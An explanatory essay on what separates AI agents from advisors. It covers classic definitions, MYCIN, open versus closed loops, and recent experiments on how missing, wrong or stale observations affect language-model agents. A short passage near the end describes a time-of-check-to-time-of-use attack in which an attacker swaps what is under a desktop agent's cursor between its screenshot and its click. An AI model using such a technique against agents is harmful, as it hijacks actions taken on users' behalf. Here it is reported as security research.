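# Sensing, goals and action: what makes an AI system an agent and not an advisor

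## What makes something an agent, and what is an advisor?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings, usually called its environment, pursues goals in them and acts on them without a person carrying out each step. The environment is whatever the system perceives and can change, such as a room, a hospital ward, a file system or a website. An advisor gives answers or recommendations and leaves it to a person to carry them out. The two can share the same software and reason equally well. For example, a language model works as an agent when it reads the output of a failing test, edits the program and runs the test again. If the model suggests the edit in a chat window and a programmer makes the change, it is working as an advisor.

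The distinction is older than language models. According to *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998), most AI researchers until the 1980s studied abilities such as learning, reasoning and vision in isolation, and expected that combining them would be straightforward. But programs that planned well in toy worlds made of blocks did not scale up to realistic ones, where a good decision can come too late to be of use. Researchers therefore became interested in agents, and in the neglected question of how to build a whole system that senses and acts. They never agreed on what counts as an agent. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) reports the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that this question is embarrassing for the field in the same way that "what is intelligence?" is for AI at large.

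### The 1998 definition

Jennings and colleagues define an agent as "a computer system, situated in some environment, that is capable of flexible autonomous action" to meet its design objectives. The key words are "situated", "autonomous" and "flexible".

A situated system receives sensory input from its environment and can perform actions that change it. Each input the system receives at a given moment is an observation, and the set of actions it can take is its action space. The system doesn't need a physical body. Wooldridge and Jennings give the example of a "softbot", a software robot whose sensors are commands that list files or report the current directory, and whose effectors (the parts that act) are commands that move or compress files.

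"A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development" (1998) describes autonomy as hard to pin down, but defines an autonomous system as one that can act without direct intervention by humans or other agents and that controls its own actions and internal state.

A flexible system is responsive, meaning that it notices changes in its environment and reacts in good time. It is also pro-active, taking the initiative to pursue goals, and social, able to interact with people and other agents when that helps.

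Sensing, goals and action do not correspond one to one with these terms. Sensing covers responsiveness and the input half of situatedness. Goals correspond to pro-activeness and to the phrase "design objectives", which means that they come from the designer, so the definition does not depend on whether a machine wants anything. A goal-directed system, in this sense, chooses actions because of the results it expects from them and changes the actions when those results change. A fixed routine, by contrast, is a sequence or set of rules that stays the same whatever its results (engineers who build on language models call this a workflow). Action combines autonomy with the output half of situatedness, since a system needs both a means of changing its environment and the freedom to use it without a person stepping in each time. The remaining term, social ability, does little to separate agents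 from advisors, because an advisor also has to communicate with people to be useful.

The 1998 definition is stricter than an earlier one by Wooldridge and Jennings, which listed autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. They had allowed that the environment an agent perceives might simply be a user at a graphical interface, so a program that only converses with its user could meet the perception condition. The 1998 definition makes situatedness a separate condition and gives the medical system MYCIN as an example of a program that fails it. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, applies the 1998 definition to agents built on language models and argues that "agentic AI" is largely a new label for what this literature had already described.

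### Rival definitions

The best-known alternative is much looser. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, count as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. This definition does not require goals. An outside observer sets a performance measure, which the system need not represent. The agent is defined by its mapping from everything it has perceived so far to its next action, which AI researchers now usually call a policy. By this standard, the square-root key on a calculator is an agent whose observations are keystrokes and whose action is the number on the display. A clock is a degenerate agent whose observations are always empty. Russell and Norvig accept such cases because they offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents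 and everything else.

That is a reasonable position for a textbook, but it does little to separate advisors from agents. Russell and Norvig's list of agent types includes a medical diagnosis system. It observes symptoms and patients' answers, and its actions are questions, tests and treatments. On this view, an advisor is an agent that acts through the people it advises. Franklin and Graesser point out the problem in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*: if every input counts as sensing and every output as acting, then every program is an agent.

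Their own definition adds three conditions. An autonomous agent must act over time, pursue its own agenda, and be able to affect what it senses later through its actions. A payroll program fails because it runs once and stops until somebody calls it again, and the cheques it prints do not normally change its next input. A spell checker that somebody runs on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that monitors typing and corrects mistakes as they occur may well pass.

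The condition about later sensing describes a closed loop, in which a system chooses each action using observations made after its earlier actions. An open-loop system follows a plan fixed at the start and does not observe what happens afterwards. An advisor also needs somebody to feed it input and to interpret and use its output, while an agent, as Franklin and Graesser remark, needs no other entity for either.

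Maes, in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, defines an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment, which it senses through sensors and changes through actuators. She contrasts this with the "closed" systems of traditional AI, and her description of them closely fits an advisor. A human operator recognises a problem and describes it to the system in symbols. The system returns a symbolic answer, which the operator then puts into effect in the domain. As far as the system's data show, nothing changes while it computes, and the operator deals with any interruption.

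All four definitions require sensing and acting. They differ on whether the system must use the goal internally and on how simple an agent can be. The 1998 definition is the most useful for telling agents from advisors, because we can see when a system meets one of its conditions but fails another.

### Two meanings of autonomy

The word "autonomy" causes confusion because writers who agree on sensors and effectors use it for different things. Jennings and colleagues mean that the system acts without direct human intervention. Russell and Norvig mean that the system's behaviour depends on its own experience and not only on the knowledge its designer built in. They mention the first usage in a footnote, giving "autonomous land vehicle" as an example, and say that their own is stronger.

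Their illustration is a clock whose owner is about to fly from California to Australia. If the manufacturer foresaw the trip and built in a mechanism to turn the hands at the right moment, the clock would show the correct time, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the manufacturer. A more realistic example is the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance of its nest. If somebody removes the ball on the way, the beetle still makes the movements of plugging the nest. Evolution built the assumption that the ball will still be there into the beetle's behaviour, which fails when that assumption is false.

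A system can be autonomous in one sense and not the other. The beetle acts without intervention, but in this routine it does not correct its behavior from experience. Suppose a diagnostic program revised its rules after every case but could only print recommendations for a physician. It would have a good deal of autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, yet it could not treat anyone. Maes avoids the confusion by using a separate word, "adaptive", for improvement with experience. An agent differs from an advisor in being able to act without direct human intervention, whether or not it learns.

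An agent that takes orders can still be autonomous. Franklin and Graesser imagine an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells it, so it asks George what to do and then does it. They consider this a borderline case of their definition but still call the agent autonomous, because its own drive motivates both steps and it therefore acts in pursuit of its own agenda. A coding agent is autonomous under the 1998 definition for a simpler reason, which is that its user chooses the task but does not type the commands.

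### MYCIN, the model advisor

MYCIN advised physicians on which antibiotics to give to patients with serious infections. Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan, Stanley Cohen and others at Stanford University built it in the 1970s. It was an expert system, a program that holds a specialist's knowledge in explicit form. MYCIN held most of its knowledge as rules of the form "if there is evidence for A and B, conclude that there is evidence for C."

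The MYCIN team first planned something closer to an agent. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the project's own history, describes a monitor that would read data from three Stanford computers (pharmacy, clinical laboratory and bacteriology) and warn physicians about inappropriate prescriptions. The team soon saw that such a monitor would first have to be an expert in choosing antibiotics. An advisor could supply that expertise using data a physician typed in. This was quicker to build because nobody had to link the three computers, which is partly why MYCIN became an advisor.

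During a consultation, the program reasoned backwards from the conclusion. It started from the aim of finding a therapy, looked for rules that could establish one, then for rules that could establish the conditions of those rules, and printed a question whenever it needed a fact that only the physician could supply. AI researchers call this method "goal-directed" reasoning, but the goal here is a conclusion for the program to establish, not a state of the patient for it to bring about.

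The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows how much of the work the user did. The patient was a real 34-year-old man with suspected meningitis, though his physicians did not use MYCIN to choose his treatment. The program printed 43 numbered questions, including whether he had an abnormal chest X-ray or a rash and whether he had ever had neurosurgery. The physician could answer "unknown", or type WHY to see the reason for a question. When the user typed WHY at the question about burns, the program displayed a rule that treats a serious burn as suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.5, for one particular bacterium. The last question was about the patient's weight, which was 70 kilograms. The program then recommended 3.5 grams of ampicillin every four hours, calculated at 50 milligrams per kilogram, together with gentamicin, and printed a note to monitor the concentrations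 in the blood.

MYCIN relied on a physician for both sensing and action. Every X-ray, rash and laboratory value reached the program as typed text. It could correct a misspelling of "male" but could not check the patient's sex. Its output was a paragraph on a terminal, and the physician had to act on it. If nobody gave the drug, or if the patient got worse on it, the program received no signal of this unless someone came back and typed it in.

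MYCIN's reasoning was very good. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) took ten difficult cases of meningitis and summarized each in detail. They collected ten prescriptions per case: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. The raters judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members, 57.5% for the treatment actually given and 30% for the student. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable pathogen. In the three cases where its prescription did not get majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone and at least half of the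 raters preferred a combination.

Ten cases is a small number, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and MYCIN led the best-rated faculty member by only two ratings out of eighty, so it is safer to say that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it beat them. The study's design matters more for the distinction between agents and advisors. Every Stanford prescriber in the test, human or machine, worked from the same written summary, and none had to examine a patient or give a drug. The study therefore compared only their judgement, after a person had done the sensing and before anyone had to act.

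Outside the test, those parts of the job still had to be done, and MYCIN never entered routine use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives the reasons. Most physicians seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics and felt no need for advice. Those who wanted it would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of them by copying out laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could have taken half an hour or an hour. The team considered linking MYCIN to the laboratory computers but lacked the resources. There were also unrelated obstacles, since two of the project's infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford and money for extending the program's knowledge was hard to find. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that the builders never ran the test they had intended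 on the wards, and that they retired the infectious disease knowledge base in 1978. Within five years new antibiotics had made much of it obsolete.

Being an advisor does not by itself explain why MYCIN failed, because its successor ONCOCIN was also an advisor and went into limited use in a Stanford clinic in May 1981. ONCOCIN helped physicians manage chemotherapy, and they could accept or change its recommendations. A session took five to seven minutes and replaced a form that the physicians would otherwise have filled in by hand. The builders had made it less work for a person to act as the system's sensor. The person still made the decision and gave the drugs, and nobody seems to have regarded that as a defect.

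Advisors of this type are still used in the same branch of medicine. The *Comparison of OneChoice AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Recommendations with Infectious Disease Specialists* used much the same design as the MYCIN evaluation, this time with urinary tract infections in Lima. Physicians agreed with the system's first recommendation about half the time, and where they disagreed, a blinded panel mostly preferred the system's choice. The study's conclusion is that prospective trials are needed to establish how the advice affects patients, a stage MYCIN never reached. Writers on AI safety have named several types of advanced system that are limited to advising, including "tool AI", which works out and displays the best action without executing it, and the "oracle", which only answers questions.

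### Systems that lack a property

The table sorts six systems by the three properties. A daemon is a program that runs in the background, and xbiff is a small daemon that shows an icon when new email arrives. A callable tool is a function that a language model can invoke, such as a web search or an email sender.

| System | Senses its environment | Pursues goals | Acts without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
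| Thermostat | Yes: temperature | No: one fixed rule | Yes: switches the heating |
| Mail-notification daemon (xbiff) | Yes: incoming mail | No: one fixed rule | Yes: displays an icon |
| MYCIN | No: a physician types in the findings | In part: reasons towards a therapy, but does not follow the patient | No: a physician prescribes |
| Planner that never looks | No: works from a model of the world fixed at the start | In part: builds a plan for its goal, but cannot revise it | Yes: executes the plan |
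| Chatbot without callable tools | No: the user describes the situation | In part: fits its answer to the request, but does not see the result | No: the user carries out the advice |
| Coding agent | Yes: reads files and test results | Yes: tries another approach when a test fails | Yes: edits files and runs commands |

The entries marked "in part" are open to argument, and so are the first two rows, where the definitions disagree. Franklin and Graesser accept the thermostat as an agent, at the very bottom of the scale, along with bacteria. Botti uses one to illustrate the cycle of perceiving, deciding and acting. Jennings and colleagues agree that thermostats and mail daemons are situated and autonomous, but deny that they are agents because they cannot act flexibly to meet their design objectives.

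They do not go through the parts of flexibility one by one, but a thermostat lacks initiative, not responsiveness, since it reacts promptly to a change in temperature. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat will go on calling for heat all winter, because that is what its rule prescribes below the set temperature. A system that pursued a warm room as a goal would treat the cold as a sign that the usual action no longer worked, and would switch on another heater or alert somebody. The daemon likewise displays its icon even if the user is away from the screen.

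More sensors and more rules do not by themselves turn a routine into the pursuit of a goal. The 1998 paper puts nuclear reactor control systems in the same category as thermostats, among the process controllers that sense and act but do not qualify as agents. This seems harsh on some reactor controllers, which may well choose between several ways of reaching a safe state, and a few of them might qualify on closer inspection.

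We can describe a thermostat as having the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees. Wooldridge and Jennings discuss a similar case from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. Neither description is useful, because we already understand the mechanism and can predict what the device will do without it. Describing a coding agent as having a goal is more useful. Nobody can list in advance the edits it will make, but anyone who knows it is trying to make the tests pass can predict a good deal about the final result.

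The table also shows why none of the three properties can substitute for another. The planner has a goal and can act, but it cannot detect that somebody has moved a block after it made its plan, and a better goal or more freedom to act would not change that. The thermostat has fresh observations and acts on them unaided, but it has no basis for choosing a different action when its usual one stops working. MYCIN could not give a patient a dose of medicine, even though eight specialists rated its judgement as equal to that of their peers.

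## Why must an agent perceive the current state of the world?

An agent has to keep perceiving its environment because its actions sometimes fail, and because other people and processes change things while it works. A plan made at the start can reflect only the information the system had then, which may be enough for a short task in a stable environment but rarely is for a long task in one that changes often.

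### Open loop and closed loop

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the environments in which researchers train and test agents, define the two kinds of loop formally. At each step t the system receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action it might choose. In an open loop, that probability depends on the first observation alone:

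π(aₜ | o₀)

In a closed loop, it depends on the whole history of what the system has observed and done so far:

π(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

An open-loop system follows a plan fixed in advance, so it can take a different action at each step without checking the results of earlier ones. Li and colleagues give the example of HuggingGPT, in which a language model splits a request into subtasks for other AI models and fixes the entire sequence before any of them runs. By contrast, a coding agent that reads the test results before making its next edit works in a closed loop.

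A closed-loop policy can ignore everything after o₀, so every open-loop policy is a special case of a closed-loop one. The best closed-loop policy therefore does at least as well on average as the best open-loop policy, as long as observing carries no penalty. This guarantee covers only the best closed-loop policy. A system that misinterprets its observations can do worse than one that never looks, as some of the agents in the experiments below did.

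An agent built on a language model relies on the software around the model, called the harness, to return the results of its actions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the model keeps no memory of its own from one step to the next and has access only to the text the harness passes to it. The harness carries out each action and adds the result to the text for the next step. If it left the results out, the model would have to choose its next action without knowing what the last one did.

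### What is an observation worth?

Suppose that a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of going wrong, and that one uncorrected error ruins the outcome. A system that executes the plan without observing the results succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the system observes the result of each step and can repair nine errors in ten, the chance of an uncorrected error falls to 0.5% per step and the chance of success rises to 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%. With fifty steps, the chance of success is about 8% without observation and about 78% with it.

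The blind system would have to make a tenth as many errors to do as well. The calculation assumes that the system recognises an error when it sees one, which is optimistic, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may look at a wrong result and see nothing to fix.

A second example shows how much a single observation can be worth. A traveller can choose between a road that always takes 25 minutes and a bridge that takes 10 minutes if it is open. If the bridge is closed, the traveller has to turn back and go round, which takes 60 minutes in total. There is a 20% chance that it is closed. Without any information, the bridge is the better choice, at an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 minutes. A traveller who checks first will take the bridge when it is open and the road when it is closed, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 13 minutes, not counting the time spent checking. Checking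 is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than 7 minutes.

The value of checking depends on how uncertain the traveller is. If p is the chance that the bridge is closed, checking saves 35p minutes when p is below 0.3 and 15(1 − p) minutes when it is above. The saving peaks at 10.5 minutes when p is 0.3, where the two routes look equally good, and falls to zero when the traveller is certain. It is also zero if no answer could change the decision. If the road took 70 minutes, the traveller would take the bridge whatever its state, and checking would waste time.

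Looking is an action, and an agent can be at fault for failing to take it. Russell and Norvig discuss an agent that crosses a busy road without looking both ways and so does not perceive an approaching truck. They judge the crossing irrational even given what the agent had perceived, because crossing without looking is too risky and a rational agent would have looked first. By contrast, they consider a pedestrian who crosses an empty street and is killed by a cargo door falling off an airliner to be unlucky but not irrational, because he could not have foreseen the accident.

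### STRIPS, Brooks and the hybrids

STRIPS, the best-known early AI planning system, is a real precedent for the planner that never looks. Jennings and colleagues describe planners of this type as working from a symbolic model of the environment, a specification of the available actions, and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the system can take it, a "delete" list of facts it makes false, and an "add" list of facts it makes true. In the blocks world, picking up block A requires an empty hand and nothing on top of A. The action deletes the fact that the hand is empty and adds the fact that the hand is holding A. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal, and the system then carries it out.

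The add and delete lists are predictions. They allow the planner to work out what the world will be like after ten actions without taking any of them, which makes planning useful. But if the gripper drops A at the third step, the model will still show A in the gripper.

The method also assumes that the world does not change while the planner computes. Jennings and colleagues call this property "calculative rationality", meaning that the system's eventual action would have been the best one when it started to compute. By the time it finishes, that action may be useless. The delay can be long, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the complexity of the task. In the 1980s David Chapman showed that planning from first principles is in many circumstances undecidable, meaning that no algorithm is guaranteed to reach an answer.

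In response to these troubles, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligence arises from the interaction between an agent and its environment, so a theorem prover or an expert system such as MYCIN cannot have it alone. His "subsumption architecture" consisted of simple behaviours that continually turned sensor readings into actions, without a symbolic model or search. The behaviours were arranged in layers, with basic ones such as avoiding obstacles at the bottom, and one behaviour could suppress the output of another. Such a robot has no plan, so when somebody steps in front of it, it turns aside in response to its current sensor readings.

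A purely reactive system has no model of the world that could become outdated, and this approach works impressively in some applications. But the robot must get all the information it needs from its immediate surroundings. It could avoid a pedestrian, but it could not change its route to avoid a closed bridge ten kilometres away. Jennings and colleagues add that it is hard to see how such a system could learn from experience. Designers also had to develop these systems by trial and error, because they did not fully understand the interactions that produced the overall behaviour. Most of the successful systems had fewer than ten layers.

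By the early 1990s most researchers accepted that the majority of problems need both planning and quick reactions. They built hybrid architectures, typically with three layers. The bottom layer reacted to raw sensor input, the middle one reasoned with symbolic knowledge, and the top one dealt with other agents.

Language models have revived the old problem because they are good at planning ahead but slow to respond. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) describes a hybrid system in which a fast component handles immediate reactions while a language model prepares an ordered list of subgoals. The system continually computes a staleness score, which measures how far the current state has moved from the state at the time of planning. When the score reaches a set threshold, the language model makes a new plan.

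### The dung beetle's mistake

Sensors do not help a system if they do not affect what it does. Russell and Norvig's travelling clock shows the wrong time in Australia because it cannot perceive where it is, so nobody blames it for the error. Their dung beetle, which tries to plug its nest with a ball it no longer holds, is more troubling because it does have senses. Its routine assumes that the previous step succeeded, much as a STRIPS plan does, so the missing ball does not change what it does next.

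Language-model agents can make the same mistake. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of hallucination in agents, includes situations in which the agent's last action left the environment visibly unchanged. An agent scores 2 if it recognises the failure and adjusts, for example by retrying or choosing another method, 1 if it adjusts without mentioning the failure, and 0 if it carries on as though the action had worked. An agent that scores 0 is formally in a closed loop, since the unchanged screen is part of its history, but it acts as if the loop were open.

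### Experiments that remove feedback

Several experiments from 2026 take feedback away from language models and measure the effect, but they don't all remove the same kind of feedback. Observations give information about the environment, such as a listing that shows a file is missing, while a checker's messages assess the system's work, such as a note that step four breaks a rule. Only removing observations tests what sensing contributes.

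Experimenters can let an agent perceive the state of the world without telling it how well it is doing. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) has a "blind" condition that withholds the checker's verdict, including scores and a list of which parts of the goal the agent has achieved. The agent still sees the outcomes of its actions, changes of state and execution errors.

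Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested how agents perform when their observations are missing or wrong. The agents searched a Wikipedia-like environment to answer questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several pages, or to verify claims from FEVER. Depending on the condition, searches returned the right evidence, no evidence, or paragraphs from the wrong pages, while the prompt, the available actions and the number of steps stayed the same. HotpotQA scores measure word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100, and FEVER scores are percentages of correct verdicts.

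| Task and model | Correct observations | No observations | Wrong observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

Without observations, Qwen2.5-7B lost half of its HotpotQA score but GPT-4o lost only a fifth, presumably because it had learned more of the answers in training. As with the bridge, an observation is less useful when the system already has the information. These models are old, and GPT-4o was tested on only 100 questions. A bigger limitation is that an encyclopedia does not change while the agent reads it or in response to the agent's actions. The experiment therefore shows the value of finding out unknown facts, but provides little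 evidence about the value of keeping up with a changing situation.

*Run, Read Back, Refine* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that does change its environment by writing, running and revising scripts for commercial chip-design software. The researchers varied the feedback the agent received after each run, keeping the model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), the access to documentation and the set of 449 tasks the same. The agent solved 68.8% of the tasks with no feedback, 71.9% with only "pass" or "fail", and 76.5% with a full report.

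The full report mixes observation with checking. It contains the printed output and the state of the design, but also the result of each test the script had to pass. Sensing accounts for some of the 7.7-point difference between no report and the full report, but the figures don't show how much.

Liu and colleagues claim much more for observation, crediting it with the 56.8-point gap between the full system (76.5%) and the model with no tools (19.7%). This seems too generous, because much of what the tools added was documentation, which contains nothing about the current state of a design. With documentation but no ability to run scripts, the agent reached 68.6%. With the ability to run scripts but no documentation, it reached 66.2%, partly because it used trial runs to look up commands it did not know. Stored knowledge and observation can evidently substitute for each other to a large extent,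 so crediting the whole gap to either is misleading.

The agent also made the most tool calls when its only feedback was "pass" or "fail", averaging 43 per task against 26 with the full report. Without being told what was wrong, it kept guessing. Something similar happened with one of the design programs, whose error messages almost never include a line number. The agent typically ran 23 scripts on tasks where it ran out of time, compared with 4 on tasks it solved.

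Two other experiments tested only checkers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, asked language models for complete plans in the blocks world and had a symbolic checker return the errors for up to five rounds. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 35.5% to 69.5%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 99.1% to 100%. The gain came from correcting errors in the written plans, since no block moved and the models received no information about the state of the world beyond the problem description.

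*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for missions with trucks and robotic arms. This system also gets its feedback before anything runs. In the paper's worked example, two trucks on direct routes would reach the crossing at the same moment, and the software detects the conflict from a mathematical model of their motion. With GPT-5, the system produced a feasible execution that satisfied the mission 87.9% of the time. A good model of motion can therefore replace some sensing, provided that the real trucks behave like the modelled ones.

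### Acting on outdated information

An agent can look carefully and still act on information that is no longer true. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) describes an assistant that chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the electricity company announces that the substation supplying the restaurant's district will be off from 19:50, so a choice that was right when the assistant made it is wrong by dinner time.

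If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the probability that it still holds after a time τ is e^(−λτ). Here τ is the age of the information when the system decides plus the wait between deciding and acting. Better searching can reduce the age to zero but doesn't shorten the wait. For a fact that changes on average once in ten hours, a three-hour wait leaves at most an e^(−0.3), or 74%, chance that it still holds, however fresh the information was when the system decided. The system can improve on that only by observing again during the wait.

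Merimi and colleagues tested this with fictional decisions and streams of news. In one set of 75 decisions, later news made the original choice wrong in 48 cases, and the other 27 should have stood. A model that received no later news kept every choice and scored 27 out of 75, or 36%, which follows from the test's design and doesn't measure the model's ability. Given everything published in the meantime, about 128 items per decision, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 96% right and GPT-6.1 Sol 100%. A simple filter delivered only 56% of the decisive notices. A model that changed its choice only when it received the decisive notice would be expected to score about 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.56, or 72%, and the three models tested scored between 72% and 73.3%. For these decisions, whether a model received the decisive news affected its score far more than how well it reasoned.

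That was less true of weaker models. In another set of decisions, Qwen3-235B received only the related news and abandoned every choice where the disruption would end before the planned activity began, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all of them. A system has to notice a reported change and also work out when it applies.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found a related weakness in small models that had to track a state through a series of changes. In 53 of 122 pairs of cases, Qwen3-8B, when answering without reasoning step by step, used an outdated initial value both to describe the state and to choose its action. For Qwen3.5-9B the figure was 47 of 303. Including a correct description of the state in the prompt did not ensure a safe action.

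Liu and colleagues also tested stale feedback. On the 158 tasks for one of their design programs, they gave the agent the state left by its previous run instead of the latest state. The agent solved 73.0% of the tasks, compared with 82.5% with current feedback and 73.4% with no feedback, so feedback that was one step late seems to have been about as useful as none.

An agent also needs to judge when to look again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) introduces TicToc, a test in which time passes between a user's messages. An agent loses marks for relying on an old result that is probably out of date, or for repeating a search when little time has passed or the environment is static. Similarly, *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tests whether an agent consults a clock before answering a follow-up question about a scheduled event, and whether it still treats the event as upcoming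 after the date has passed.

Sometimes the delay lasts only seconds. An agent that operates software through the screen takes a screenshot, thinks, and clicks, and the screen can change in between. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) compares such agents under three conditions, Paused, Replay and Live. In Replay, the agent sees the task evolve but its response remains valid, while in Live, the changes can make the response wrong before it takes effect. The comparison shows whether changes in the task affect the outcome. Finer experiments then vary which observation can influence the decision, when the agent commits to it, or when the action arrives. These experiments help to show whether the agent failed because it missed relevant evidence, because its decision was already out of date when it committed to it, or because a later change made the action wrong. Such agents show a new form of calculative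 rationality, with a language model in place of a search algorithm.

### When looking is unnecessary, and what it costs

An agent in a static, known world does not need senses. If it knows the initial state, each action has one predictable effect and nothing else interferes, it can calculate every later state from its own actions. It would learn nothing new from further observations, like the traveller who is already certain that the bridge is open. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.1% in the blocks world without any feedback, which shows how far planning alone can go under these conditions.

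Even in a predictable environment, an agent must perceive the current state unless it already knows it. In Liu and colleagues' chip-design software, the same script applied to the same design always has the same effect, but feedback still helped because the agent did not know everything about the design. Russell and Norvig describe a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, where the lighting never varies, only parts of a certain kind come past, and the robot can only accept or reject them. Even in this simple environment, the robot needs a camera because it cannot know in advance which parts are faulty.

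An agent can also satisfy the conditions by finding out everything before it plans. In *Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with looking as needed. Their simulated robot had to fetch and arrange objects in 46 household scenes. It knew the rooms and the furniture but not where the small objects were. A version that explored the whole home before planning completed every task, but it travelled 75.6% further on average than a version that guessed where things were, went to look and revised its plan when it was wrong. The second version succeeded in 91.3% of the scenes. Yang and colleagues attribute its failures to combinations of obstacles that it handled badly, which suggests that the lack of full exploration did not cause them. In an occupied home, exploring first would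 have a further drawback because people could move things after the robot had finished.

Observation takes computing time and attention from software agents. Liu and colleagues' agent spent about 550 seconds per task with full feedback and 274 with none. More information can also reduce accuracy. In Merimi and colleagues' test, Qwen3-235B scored 78.7% when it received all the news and 92.0% when a filter passed on about 14 items per decision and dropped those that took effect too late to matter.

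Delay is a separate problem, and looking sooner does not always reduce it. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) points out that an agent that takes its next screenshot too early captures a page that is still loading and wastes a step reasoning about it, while an agent that waits too long sits idle. A fixed pause between actions will often be too short or too long, so the paper proposes that the software decide when to look, and interrupt the model's reasoning if the screen changes.

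The most serious drawback of perception is exposure to false information. In the table above, every model did far worse with wrong observations than with none. GPT-4o fell from 52.7 to 2.8 on questions that it could often answer from memory. If the traveller in the bridge example relies on a roadside sign that is wrong with probability e, the average journey takes 13 + 19e minutes. A sign that is wrong more than about 37% of the time therefore makes the trip slower than the 20 minutes it would take with no sign. A traveller who knew how unreliable the sign was would ignore it and be no worse off than without it, but the agents had no such information and mostly treated what they read as true.

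Zhang, Wan and colleagues also tested subtler errors than feeding an agent paragraphs from the wrong pages at every step, and found that these did damage too. When the misleading text was on the right topic, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still well below the 22.3 it scored with no evidence. When only the early evidence was misleading and later searches could return correct pages, its score recovered to 39.1. An agent that keeps observing can therefore correct earlier false observations, as long as some of the later ones are true. Telling the agents to be sceptical helped only modestly.

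An attacker can exploit this dependence. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) applies an old idea from computer security, the gap between the time a program checks something and the time it uses the result. For an agent that works from screenshots, this gap lasts from the screenshot to the click. If an attacker changes what is under the cursor during that time, the agent clicks on something it has never seen.

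## Why must an agent pursue goals instead of following a fixed routine?

Up-to-date observations are useful to a system only if it can change what it does in response. A fixed routine can do this in the cases its designer foresaw. A system that pursues a goal can also handle cases nobody foresaw, as long as it can roughly predict the results of its actions. This flexibility takes more computation and makes the system harder to predict, so a routine is often the better choice.

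### The digger wasp

The standard example of a fixed routine is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect, and then comes out and pulls the cricket inside as food for her young. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version of the story, she never stops repeating this, and one experimenter gave up after forty repetitions.

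The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in 1963 and compared the behaviour to a computer subroutine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later made it famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent. The wasp's senses work, since she notices that the cricket has moved and finds it. Her mistake is to repeat an inspection she has just finished.

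Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that it overstates the evidence. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported forty repetitions in 1879, but he also tested another colony of the same species, where the wasps pulled the cricket straight in after a few trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham watched a related wasp do the same after four repetitions on one day and seven on another. Wooldridge seems to have found the story in a 1931 popular science book that described Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' contrary result in a single paragraph, but he left out the Peckhams' result.

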